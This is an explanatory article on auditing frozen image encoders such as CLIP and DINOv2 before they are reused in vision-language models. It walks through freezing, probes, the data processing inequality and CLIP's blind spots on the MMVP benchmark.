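# Auditing a frozen encoder before reusing it in larger AI systems

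## What a frozen encoder is and why many systems share one

An encoder is a trained neural network that turns an input, such as an image or a sound clip, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other components of an AI system use. The set of vectors it produces for an input is its representation of that input. Developers often reuse an existing encoder by freezing it, which means keeping its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged while they train the components around it. Most of the evidence about frozen encoders comes from vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that receive images through a vision encoder, but robot controllers, search tools and speech systems use frozen encoders too.

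Reusing an encoder saves work, but it can also spread the encoder's faults. If an encoder fails to record some feature of an image, every system built on it starts from the same incomplete record. Whether developers should audit an encoder first depends partly on how these systems work. This is easiest to follow with a single image.

### From an image to an answer

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a parked van and asks whether its side door is open. Muse Glimmer 30B is an open model that Meta designed to run software agents on consumer hardware. Based on the sizes given in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Muse Glimmer team, 2026), it would process the photograph as follows.

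1. Software resizes the photograph, say to 448 × 448 pixels, and divides it into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side. That makes 1,024 patches.
2. The vision encoder, a network of 50 layers and about 1.8 billion weights, turns each patch into a vector of 1,536 numbers. These vectors are the patch tokens. The layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a piece of the door also depends on the rest of the picture. Many encoders produce a summary token as well (often labelled CLS), a single vector for the whole image.
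3. A merging step combines each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors into one. This leaves 256 vectors, each covering 28 × 28 pixels.
4. A small trained network, the projector, converts each of these into a vector of 6,656 numbers, the size that the language model uses for pieces of words.
5. The language model takes the 256 image vectors together with the vectors for the question and produces an answer, one piece of text at a time.

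Meta kept the encoder frozen throughout training, so only the later components adapted to it. A common recipe also keeps the encoder frozen and trains the later components in two stages. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used this recipe in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* to build 210 VLMs from 70 encoders and three language models. They first trained the projector alone on about 558,000 examples, then the projector and the language model together on about 665,000 more.

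The language model never receives the photograph. If the van with its door open and the van with its door closed produced identical vectors, every later component would compute the same answer for both, however capable it was. Two different photographs almost never produce identical vectors, so the usual worry is that the difference is very small or takes a form that the projector and language model have not learned to use.

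Researchers commonly compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line is the product of their lengths. The value runs from −1 to 1. It is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and exactly 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), because they point the same way. A cosine similarity close to 1 between the two van photographs would be a warning that the encoder barely separates them, but not proof, because a trained component can sometimes exploit a small difference.

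### How training shapes what an encoder records

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce one vector per item, scaled to length 1, and training raises the cosine similarity of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones. For image i in a batch, with image vector zᵢ and caption vectors wⱼ, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is:

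−log [ exp(zᵢ · wᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · wⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the share of the total score that goes to the correct caption. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates close competitors. A mirror-image term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 32,768 pairs at a time. SigLIP, a widely used variant from Google, replaces the competition within the batch with a separate match-or-no-match decision for each pair.

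This loss rewards whatever helps pick out the right caption. If captions rarely mention whether a van's door is open, training does little to preserve that detail. Yang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) noted in *Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs* that several studies had reported that CLIP-family encoders lack visual detail.

Image-only self-supervised training uses no captions. The best-known example is DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million curated images. Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student processes large and small crops of an image and learns to match the summary token that the teacher produces from a large crop. It also learns to predict the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student, and another loss term keeps the vectors of different images apart. According to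 *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026), a study of models that control robots, the resulting features lean towards geometry and object parts.

DINOv2 and CLIP probably each capture useful information that the other misses, so neither kind of training is simply better. Yang and colleagues (2024) cite findings that VLMs built on DINOv2 alone often perform worse than those built on CLIP, but that VLMs combining both encoders' features clearly outperform those using CLIP alone.

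A probe tests for a particular concept. To test for open doors, a researcher would label a few thousand photographs of vans by whether a door is open, run them through the frozen encoder, train a small classifier on some of the resulting vectors, and test it on the rest. The classifier is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Brown and colleagues did a broader test on ImageNet, a standard collection of images in 1,000 categories. They averaged each image's 256 patch tokens into one vector and trained a linear classifier on 50 images per category. High accuracy on new images shows that the vectors carry the information. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because averaging may have blurred a small detail, or the information may take a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

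### Why developers freeze an encoder

The plainest reason to freeze an encoder is that it saves computation and memory. Training a network involves a forward pass, which computes its output, and a backward pass, which takes more computation and works out how to change each weight. A frozen encoder needs only the forward pass, which Brown and colleagues count as one third of the computation used in training. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity, reports that freezing the model's SigLIP encoder halved the memory needed for intermediate results. Data was also limited, and the paper judges that the projector and language model could do all the adapting that the data supported.

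Freezing an encoder also keeps its outputs stable. A company may have stored millions of vectors in a search database, and changing the model that produced them makes them incompatible with new ones. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids this by freezing the text model along with the encoders attached to it. Researchers who compare encoders also have reason to freeze them, because an encoder that changes during training can take over part of the projector's job and spoil the comparison.

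The closest alternative to freezing is fine-tuning, in which the developer starts from the pretrained weights and continues to update them. This can improve performance considerably. Schechter Vera and colleagues started from a Gemma 4 vision encoder and trained two versions of a model that represents images and text for search and classification. On a benchmark of image, video and document tasks, the model scored 48.18 with the encoder frozen and 52.27 with it trainable. On the image tasks alone, the gain was nearly six points. For VLMs that generate text, the same paper describes the results of earlier comparisons between freezing and updating as mixed.

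Developers can also train the encoder from random weights jointly with the language model, or omit the encoder and pass lightly processed patches directly to the language model. Google DeepMind took the second approach in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which replaces a vision encoder of 550 million weights with a single projection of 35 million, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The company's earlier *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the more traditional choice of using one frozen encoder for three sizes of model, "for simplicity".

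| Model | Vision encoder | Treatment | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B, 27B), March 2025 | SigLIP, 400M weights | Frozen | *Gemma 3 Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL, 2025 | Pretrained | Updated | Brown and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 except 12B, July 2026 | 150M or 550M weights | Frozen | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| Gemma 4 12B, July 2026 | None | Dropped | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
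| Kimi K3, 2026 | MoonViT-V2, 0.4B weights | Trained from scratch with the language model | Brown and colleagues |
| VectraYX-Vision-1B, August 2026 | SigLIP | Frozen by default | *VectraYX-Vision-1B* |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, October 2026 | From Gemma 4, 167M weights | Updated (audio encoder frozen) | Schechter Vera and colleagues |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, October 2026 | Perception Encoder, 1.8B weights | Frozen | *Muse Glimmer 30B* |

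The table covers only models with public documentation, so it can't be used to estimate how common freezing is across the industry. It does show that large companies still freeze encoders in late 2026, and that the same encoders appear in more than one model. SigLIP is used in both Gemma 3 and a small cybersecurity model. EmbeddingGemma 2 contains a bit-for-bit copy of Gemma 4's audio encoder. Even an encoder that began as part of one model can be reused elsewhere. A stand-alone copy of Kimi K3's encoder, *MoonViT V2*, is available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *GroundAnything* (2026), a system for locating things in images, pairs that encoder design with Qwen3, a language model from a different family.

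### Whether developers still need a pretrained encoder

Auditing pretrained encoders would matter less if developers were about to abandon them. Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, tested what such an encoder contributes. They trained every component themselves on common data and compared designs at equal lifetime compute, the total computation of all training stages, including the encoder's own. An encoder that started from random weights and learned jointly with the language model did as well as the pretrained ones. With a language model of 1.7 billion weights, leaving out the encoder lowered the average score on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks from 44.4 to 39.0, and the score on text and charts from 38.2 to 25.2. Putting vision-only weights in the language model's first eight layers closed the gap, but enlarging the language model by as many weights as the encoder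 had contained did not.

This evidence suggests that reserving weights for vision matters and that pretraining them separately is optional. But the team pretrained its encoders on the same images it used for later training. Public encoders may have been trained on far more (SigLIP 2 trained on 40 billion image-text samples), and the study does not rule out that this gives them an advantage. The pretrained encoders also continued to learn in the main comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about freezing.

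In a smaller experiment that bears directly on freezing, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained the same 323-million-weight language model once with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder and once with a simple linear projection of the patches. They measured how well each version predicted text about an image, with the image intact and with its patches shuffled. On intact document images, the prediction loss was 0.92 with the encoder and 1.52 without it. On shuffled ones, the losses were nearly equal, at 1.62 with the encoder and 1.58 without it. The encoder's advantage therefore depended on the arrangement of the image, which includes the order of letters in a word. When the answer contained digits from a document, the image raised accuracy from 62.4% to 89.9% with the encoder, and by no more than 3.4 points without it. A randomly initialised copy of the encoder gave no such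 benefit over a run of 8 billion tokens (pieces of text or image).

The two studies seem to conflict over pretraining, probably because they trained at different scales. The shortest main runs by Brown and colleagues used as much computation as training on about 56 billion text tokens, and the longest used as much as training on more than a trillion. Pretrained weights probably give an early advantage that disappears with enough joint training. Ge and colleagues also found that large public models without encoders use image layout nearly as well as encoder-based ones. A team with modest data and hardware cannot train for that long, so a ready-made encoder remains attractive.

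A model without a separate encoder still has to do the encoder's work. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that the early-to-middle layers of Gemma 4 12B behave like an implicit encoder, and that the output depends strongly on the image vectors up to layer 22. Such a model has no separate component for a developer to inspect or pass on, so the case for auditing an encoder before reuse applies mainly to systems that still have one.

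### The argument for auditing the encoder first

A representation audit tests what an encoder records, using only its outputs, before anyone builds the full system. The argument for making it the first step has five premises:

1. The encoder misses or distorts a concept.
2. Later components do not repair this.
3. Many systems reuse the encoder and so share the fault.
4. An audit can find the fault before reuse.
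5. The finding predicts failures of the finished system.

Therefore developers should audit the encoder first.

The first premise covers two faults, missing concepts and distorted ones. A concept is missing if the representation does not preserve it, for example if the vectors contain no usable difference between open and closed doors. A concept is distorted if the encoder records it through something that merely accompanies it. For example, an encoder might detect open doors by the people who tend to stand beside them, and would then fail on an open van in an empty street. A system can also give wrong answers about a concept that the encoder recorded well, because the projector or language model does not use it. Such a concept is unused, and an audit of the encoder alone would not detect the problem.

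A larger system can sometimes work around a frozen encoder's limitations without changing its weights. Gemma 3's encoder accepts only images of 896 × 896 pixels, and its developers found that resizing could make text unreadable and small objects disappear. They therefore cut large images into crops and passed each one to the same frozen encoder. The finished system could then recover details that would have appeared lost in a test on the resized image.

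The third premise can be checked partly from records, and a bill of materials listing a system's components could help. But two systems with the same encoder can still fail on different images, because their projectors, language models and training data differ. If they do fail on different images, an audit may still be worthwhile for a single developer, but there is less benefit in doing one audit for many developers.

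The last two premises matter most in practice. An auditor has to think of the right concept to test, and the result has to help predict the behavior of a system that does not yet exist. The second premise calls for some caution. Among the four kinds of pretrained encoder that Brown and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest accuracy on the ImageNet probe produced the highest average score on visual questions. But that finding compares a broad probe with a broad average, and a narrower probe, such as one for open doors, might still predict mistakes about open doors.

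Auditing an encoder before building a system around it is attractive mainly because it can save money. Yang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that testing ten encoders by building a VLM around each takes 3,840 hours of GPU time, or about $20,000, even with a language model of only 7 billion weights. A probe needs no language model. Developers must test the finished system anyway, so the audit is useful only if it catches faults earlier or more cheaply than those tests would, or catches some that they would miss.

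## Concepts missing from an encoder, and the blind spots found in CLIP

The argument for auditing encoders starts from the premise that they miss or distort concepts. Strictly, a concept is missing if the encoder gives exactly the same vector to two images that differ in it. But nearly all the published evidence concerns vectors that are close rather than identical, and most of it comes from CLIP.

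### When two images get identical vectors

An encoder turns an image x into vectors E(x). Let x₁ show the van with its side door open and x₂ the same van with the door closed. If E(x₁) = E(x₂), the later components cannot tell the photographs apart using the vectors alone, so the system gives the same answer for both and is right about exactly one. A better language model can change which photograph the system gets right, but it will still get only one right.

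Answering at random does not raise the average above one correct answer per pair. If the system answers "open" with probability p, it is right about the first photograph with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p, and these sum to 1. If it answers the two questions independently, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

Ordinary test scores can hide such a gap. If 95% of the vans in a test set have closed doors, a system that always answers "closed" scores 95% without any information about the doors. Testing on pairs of images with opposite answers removes the advantage of always giving the more common answer.

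The general result behind the van example is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let C be the state of the door, X the photograph, Z = E(X) its vectors and Y the system's answer. If C influences the answer only through the photograph, and the photograph influences it only through the vectors, then:

I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; X)

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. It equals H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A) is the initial uncertainty about A, in bits, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains after learning B. In words, each stage of processing can lose information about the door but cannot add any.

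For example, if open and closed doors are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose that, given any photograph's vectors, one state is 90% likely and the other 10%. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.47 bits, so the vectors carry 0.53 bits of information about the door, and no later component can be right more than 90% of the time.

The inequality applies only if the system gets all its information about the door from the vectors. A depth sensor, a photograph from another angle, or a delivery note that mentions the open door could supply what the vectors lack. With an extra source S, the total information about C is I(C; Z) + I(C; S | Z), and the second term can be large even when the first is zero. S can also be another view passed through the same frozen encoder, as with Gemma 3's crops.

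The inequality also counts information that no realistic component could extract, so it is a poor guide to performance when vectors are close together but not identical. For example, *un²CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) retrained CLIP's image encoder to increase I(x; E(x)), the information that its output carries about the image. Li and colleagues attached a generator that redraws the image from CLIP's output vector, and adjusted the encoder to make the redrawing more accurate. With the generator frozen, the retrained CLIP matched 32.6% of difficult image pairs to the right captions. Training the generator as well made the redrawing very slightly more accurate, but the score fell to 27.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the image encoder's vectors drifting away from those of CLIP's text encoder.

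### When the vectors are only close

In a near-collision, an encoder gives very similar vectors to two images that people can easily tell apart. For vectors of length 1, the distance between them follows from their cosine similarity:

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 sim(u, v)

Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, and the distance between them is √0.1, or about 0.32, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors. A classifier could easily separate two points 0.32 apart if they were the only two. To recognise open doors in general, it would need a rule that works across vans of every colour, angle and background, and the similarity of one pair provides little evidence about whether such a rule exists.

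A high similarity also doesn't prove that anything is wrong. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) describes pairs of images that differ in a detail that decides the answer to a question. Their CLIP similarity averaged 0.95, although people reliably saw the differences. But the images in each pair were alike in almost every other respect, so their vectors should be close. A high similarity is suspicious only when the images differ a great deal, so an auditor needs an independent measure of how different they are.

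The auditor's choice of vectors to compare also matters. CLIP similarity normally uses a single vector for the whole image, while most VLMs receive the patch tokens. Two photographs can have nearly identical whole-image vectors and still differ clearly in the patch tokens that show the door. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that frozen encoders retain spatial directions that the usual scores miss, and there is further evidence that VLMs recover details CLIP seems to have lost.

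### Why encoders lose details

#### Captions that leave things out

CLIP learns from captions that people wrote for purposes other than training encoders. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) traces what these captions leave out to ordinary habits of communication. Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because mentioning the positions would suggest that they matter. People rarely count objects when "a group" is enough, and they almost never mention what is not in the picture.

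To measure the effect, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections of captions for keywords such as "right of". They then checked by hand 100 matches per concept in each collection, to exclude phrases like "right of way", and estimated how often captions expressed the concept.

| Concept | LAION-2B (web captions) | COCO (annotators' captions) | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
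|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 16.8% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Time (before or after an event) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

LAION-2B is the training data of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are VLMs. On tests of these four skills, open models scored 54 points below people on average. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. But the instructions given to annotators did make a difference. For the same photographs, the instructions used for LLaVA and Molmo produced two to three times as many mentions of counts and positions as COCO's. Models also improved when Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned them on captions written to include the missing information. This makes captions a likely cause of the failures.

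In a more controlled comparison, Brown and colleagues pretrained the same encoder architecture on the same images with the same amount of computation, once with CLIP's method and once with an image-only method modelled on DINOv2. They then built a VLM on each encoder, using a 1.7-billion-weight language model. On questions that depend mainly on visual detail, the image-only version scored 55.5% and the CLIP version 50.2%. The encoders continued to learn during later training, which may have reduced the difference. With a 4-billion-weight language model and less computation, the gap was under two points.

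If sparse captions are a cause, richer ones should help. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) describes a version of CLIP trained on long captions and on images edited to change one detail, with the text changed to match. It reports a substantial improvement on the difficult pairs described below. Other developers have changed the training objective instead. According to *FineViT* (2026), SigLIP 2 adds losses similar to DINOv2's, which require the encoder to keep local features that training on captions alone would not reward.

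#### Rare and varied concepts

A concept can also be scarce in the data. Spatial relations appear in about 0.1% of LAION-2B captions, compared with 3.2% for the word "black" alone. But 0.1% of roughly two billion captions is still about two million examples, so scarcity is probably not the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues point out that colours are also easier to learn because they look much the same wherever they appear. A black shoe and a black horse share a visible property, but the moments before a game and before an exam have almost nothing visible in common. An encoder probably needs more examples of a concept when its appearance varies more.

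#### Resolution

Resizing an image can remove details before the encoder receives it. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a 50-pixel door gap to less than 3 pixels. If the gap becomes too small to show in the resized image, the encoder receives the same input whether the door is open or closed, so the concept is strictly absent.

*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) suggests how much image resolution can matter. On RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate the object that a phrase describes, a VLM with a CLIP encoder scored 68.1% with images 224 pixels wide and 72.3% at 336. With a SigLIP encoder, the score rose from 63.9% at 224 pixels to 71.6% at 384. The larger images also produced more patch tokens, so finer image detail may not account for the whole gain.

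#### Pooling

Pooling combines the patch tokens into one vector, for example by averaging them. Suppose a door covers 4 of 256 patches, and opening it changes each of those four tokens by the same vector d. The average of all the tokens then changes by 4d/256, or d/64, which differences in lighting or background may easily outweigh. Averaging also ignores the order of the tokens, so it can preserve left and right only if the tokens themselves encode their positions.

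CLIP computes its summary with learned weights instead of a plain average, but it still has to compress the image into one vector, which loses information. Some of this loss showed when the generator that Li and colleagues used redrew pictures from the original CLIP's vector and missed features such as the direction an object faced or its place in the scene. A search tool that stores only summary vectors lacks this information too, while a VLM that receives the patch tokens may still have it.

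### How researchers found CLIP's blind spots

The best-known study of missing concepts is *Eyes Wide Shut?* by Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024). They used DINOv2 as an independent measure of how different two images are, so that they could find failures automatically, without guessing in advance which concepts CLIP might miss.

They encoded images from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of attractive web images, with both encoders. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called these CLIP-blind pairs. A similarity below 0.6 means the vectors are more than 53 degrees apart, so the two encoders disagreed strongly. For each pair, they identified the visible difference and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed.

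The result was the Multimodal Visual Patterns benchmark (MMVP), which has 150 image pairs and 300 questions. *ESC* (2026) notes that the two images in a pair share a question and answer options but have different correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25%.

Four human participants answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, got 38.7% of the pairs right, and LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a CLIP encoder, got 24.7%. The human figure counts single questions and the model figures count pairs, so they are not directly comparable. But each wrong answer can affect only one pair, so people must have got at least 91% of pairs right, more than 50 points above GPT-4V.

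The original LLaVA scored only 5.5%, far below chance. A system that usually gives the same answer for both images would score this low. It might do so because it receives nearly identical vectors for them, or because it largely ignores the images and relies on the wording of the question. Tong and colleagues tried to rule out problems with wording by swapping the answer options and changing their labels. GPT-4V's score hardly changed, at 40.3% and 37.3%. This shows that the format did not cause the low scores, but the fault could still be in the encoder, the projector or the language model.

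#### Nine patterns and the effect of scale

Tong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find general patterns in the questions, and it identified nine. They then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, to test CLIP-type models without a language model attached. (Despite the names, MMVP is the benchmark that tests full VLMs.) MMVP-VLM has 15 image pairs for each pattern, and the model has to match both images in a pair to the right short descriptions.

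The table shows the original CLIP's scores on MMVP-VLM and the best score that any of ten CLIP-type encoders achieved on each pattern. The last column is from *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which later tested 11 full VLMs on MMVP itself, using its own sorting of the questions into the nine patterns.

| Pattern | CLIP ViT-L/14 (224 pixels) | Best of ten encoders | Average of 11 VLMs on MMVP pairs |
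|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3% | 26.7% | 80.3% |
| State and condition | 20.0% | 73.3% | 63.0% |
| Quantity and count | 20.0% | 40.0% | 56.1% |
| Position and relations | 13.3% | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| Color and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0% | 46.7% | 69.1% |
| Text | 6.7% | 26.7% | 67.0% |
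| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3% | 53.3% | 58.0% |

Tong and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data solved only two of the nine patterns, color and state. Size alone also seems insufficient to raise the overall scores, since an EVA02 model with 5 billion weights averaged 33.3%, while a SigLIP model with 0.9 billion averaged 37.8%. Higher resolution did not help much either. Going from 224 to 336 pixels raised the original CLIP's average from 19.3% to 20.0%, and SigLIP's score fell slightly at 384 pixels.

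The exact count of seven unsolved patterns is less certain, because each pattern has only 15 pairs and a single pair changes its score by 6.7 points. The study counts color as improved and viewpoint as unsolved, although the best score beat the original CLIP's by only two pairs on color and by six on viewpoint. The baseline also differs between papers by one pair out of 135, with Tong and colleagues reporting 19.3% for the original CLIP and *VITRIX-CLIPIN* reporting 18.5%.

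The researchers also used the original CLIP to select the images, which partly explains its low score. The other nine encoders played no part in the selection, so their averages of 20.0% to 39.3% are better evidence that the weakness is common to the family. The 336-pixel version from the same developer, the original's closest relative, had the lowest average of the nine.

### Whether CLIP's gaps explain the errors of VLMs

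Tong and colleagues argued that VLMs inherit CLIP's weaknesses. Their main evidence was a correlation between CLIP's scores and those of VLMs across the nine patterns. The VLMs tended to do badly on the patterns where CLIP did badly.

Nine points are very few for a correlation. The uncertainty is usually estimated with Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r to atanh(r), whose standard error is about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.7 and n = 9, atanh(r) is 0.87 with a standard error of 0.41. Converting the ends of the 95% interval back gives correlations from about 0.07 to 0.93. The same calculation for each VLM gives the following intervals.

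| VLM | Correlation with CLIP | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Bard | 0.79 | 0.27 to 0.95 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.94 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4V | 0.31 | −0.45 to 0.81 |

These results make it likely that the correlation for LLaVA-1.5 is positive, but for most of the others it could be anything from negligible to very strong. The intervals also somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they treat the nine patterns as a random sample, whereas GPT-4 derived them from the test questions.

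A single pattern can also change the correlation substantially. Color has by far the highest value in the first column of the table of patterns. The correlation between that column and the averages of the 11 newer VLMs is 0.39 with color included and about −0.1 without it. Those VLMs use other or undisclosed encoders, so this does not refute the finding for LLaVA-1.5. It does suggest that the original CLIP's profile of weaknesses is of little use for predicting the weaknesses of current VLMs in general.

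Even a strong correlation could also arise because some patterns are hard for any system to learn. That would explain why Bard and Gemini, whose encoders Google had not disclosed, correlated with CLIP about as strongly as InstructBLIP, which is known to use CLIP. MMVP also has no comparison set of image pairs that CLIP separates well. If VLMs did equally badly on questions about those pairs, near-collisions in CLIP could not be the reason.

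MMVP-VLM tests CLIP's image encoder together with its text encoder, which a VLM does not use. If CLIP fails to match "a dog facing left" to the right picture, its text encoder may not have captured the word "left", while the image vectors still record the direction. Tong and colleagues cite findings that CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered bag of words. Low scores on MMVP-VLM are therefore weaker evidence of a missing concept than they appear. MMVP-VLM also cannot test an image-only encoder such as DINOv2, which has no text encoder.

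### What happens when the encoder changes

Changing the encoder and seeing whether the VLM improves is a better test of whether the encoder causes the errors. Tong and colleagues did this by combining CLIP with DINOv2, which they called a mixture of features.

Their simpler version adds the two sets of vectors before the projector, as α · CLIP + (1 − α) · DINOv2. They tried this with LLaVA and trained the later components the same way each time. As the share of DINOv2 rose from zero to 75%, the MMVP score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but LLaVA's score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, the MMVP score dropped to 13.4% and the instruction score to 68.5. DINOv2 was trained without text, so its vectors are probably harder for the language model to use.

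The other version keeps the two encoders separate. Each has its own projector, and the language model receives their tokens alternately, in order of position in the image. This raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7% without making it worse at following instructions. It also doubled the number of image tokens from 256 to 512, but the extra tokens alone cannot explain the gain, because LLaVA with CLIP at a higher resolution used 576 tokens and scored 6.0%.

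With the stronger LLaVA-1.5, interleaving helped less and had clearer drawbacks. At a resolution of 336 pixels, it raised the MMVP score from 24.7% to 31.3%, which is ten more pairs out of 150. But the score fell from 61.3% to 58.7% on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, and from 67.7% to 65.4% on the general benchmark MMBench. The system also had to run two encoders and process 1,152 image tokens instead of 576.

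The loss in reading text fits what is known about image-only encoders. Yang and colleagues found that a VLM with the original CLIP scored about 25% on TextVQA, while one with the same language model and an image-only encoder trained by DINOv2's method scored about 11%. Combining encoders therefore fills some gaps but creates others unless the system has enough capacity to use both.

Adding DINOv2 is also almost certain to help more on MMVP than on visual details in general, because MMVP contains only images that DINOv2 separates. This selection does not explain the entire effect, however. When Tong and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with MAE, an image-only encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden patches, LLaVA-1.5 still improved from 24.7% to 27.3%, a gain of four pairs.

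#### Retraining CLIP itself

Li and colleagues tried to repair CLIP without adding a second encoder, by retraining it with an image generator. Its score on MMVP-VLM rose from 19.3% to 32.6%. When they used the retrained encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and trained the later components as usual, the MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 31.3%, and scores on several other tests of visual detail rose by one to five points. This is the best evidence here that the encoder caused some of the errors, because the researchers changed nothing else and never used DINOv2 in training.

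Even so, a better encoder score does not always lead to a better VLM score. DIVA, an earlier method of the same type, reached only 25.9% on MMVP-VLM but produced the same 31.3% in LLaVA-1.5. A higher average can also hide a loss in one category. On orientation and direction, the encoder by Li and colleagues went from two correct pairs out of 15 to none. A developer who needed to know which way vehicles were facing might have been better off with the original encoder.

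*Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) takes another approach, adjusting CLIP so that the similarities between its vectors resemble those in DINOv2, and also reports better results on MMVP-VLM. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a similar adjustment with CLIP's usual training and a penalty for moving too far from the original vectors. Their encoder reached 24.2% on MMVP-VLM, compared with 19.0% for an earlier retraining method.

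Wang and colleagues then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the projector or language model. Performance across eight benchmarks showed no net change. Their gain on MMVP-VLM was smaller than that of Li and colleagues, which may partly explain this, but the lack of retraining probably matters too. The projector was trained on the old encoder's vectors, so it has not learned what the new ones contain. Replacing a shared frozen encoder with a better one may therefore not fix existing systems until developers retrain the components that depend on it.

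### Gaps that this method cannot find

The search for CLIP-blind pairs finds a gap in CLIP only if DINOv2 does not share it. If both encoders give similar vectors to images of open and closed doors, the pair fails the 0.6 test and the researchers never see it. Shared gaps are likely because both encoders divide images into patches and often work on the same small, resized versions. These gaps are also the most troublesome for a developer, since combining the two encoders would not fill them.

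The search can also find only near-collisions that exist in the image collection. ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics contain many images of dogs and butterflies but probably few pairs of turbine blades that differ only by a hairline crack. An engineering firm could search its own photographs instead, but DINOv2 may not separate cracked blades from intact ones either. The firm would then need another reference, such as human labels or workshop measurements.

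The strict thresholds also exclude a pair with a CLIP similarity of 0.93, even if a VLM confuses the two images every time. Small differences are especially easy to miss, because two photographs that differ only in whether a door is open would probably have similar summary vectors in both encoders. The method is therefore best at finding large visible differences that CLIP ignores, and a short list of CLIP-blind pairs does not show that an encoder has few gaps.

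### Scores in 2025 and 2026

VLMs have improved considerably on MMVP since 2024. In the tests by Basappa and colleagues, GPT-4o got 71% of pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 69%, averaged over the nine patterns. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B scored highest, at 84%, and Grok 4 lowest, at 40%. On single questions, Llama 3.2 reached 92%, a few points below the human participants. Position and counting remained the hardest patterns.

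The samples are small, and their sizes vary widely between patterns. Judging from the reported percentages, presence of specific features covers 35 pairs and text only seven. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 11% on viewpoint, which is one pair out of nine. The images and questions have been public since 2024, so some models may have seen them in training. That might help explain why Llama 3.2, one of the older models in the group, came first.

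Published MMVP scores are not always comparable. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, scores range from about 49% to 66%. These are probably percentages of single questions answered correctly, because the weakest models score close to the 50% expected from guessing. Answering 60% of single questions correctly is much less impressive than answering both questions correctly in 60% of pairs.

The recent MMVP-VLM results described above for standalone encoders come from retrained versions of older models, so they do not show how newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 compare. SigLIP 2's additional training on local features gives some reason to expect fewer gaps, but a developer who plans to reuse it would have to test the concepts that matter for the product.

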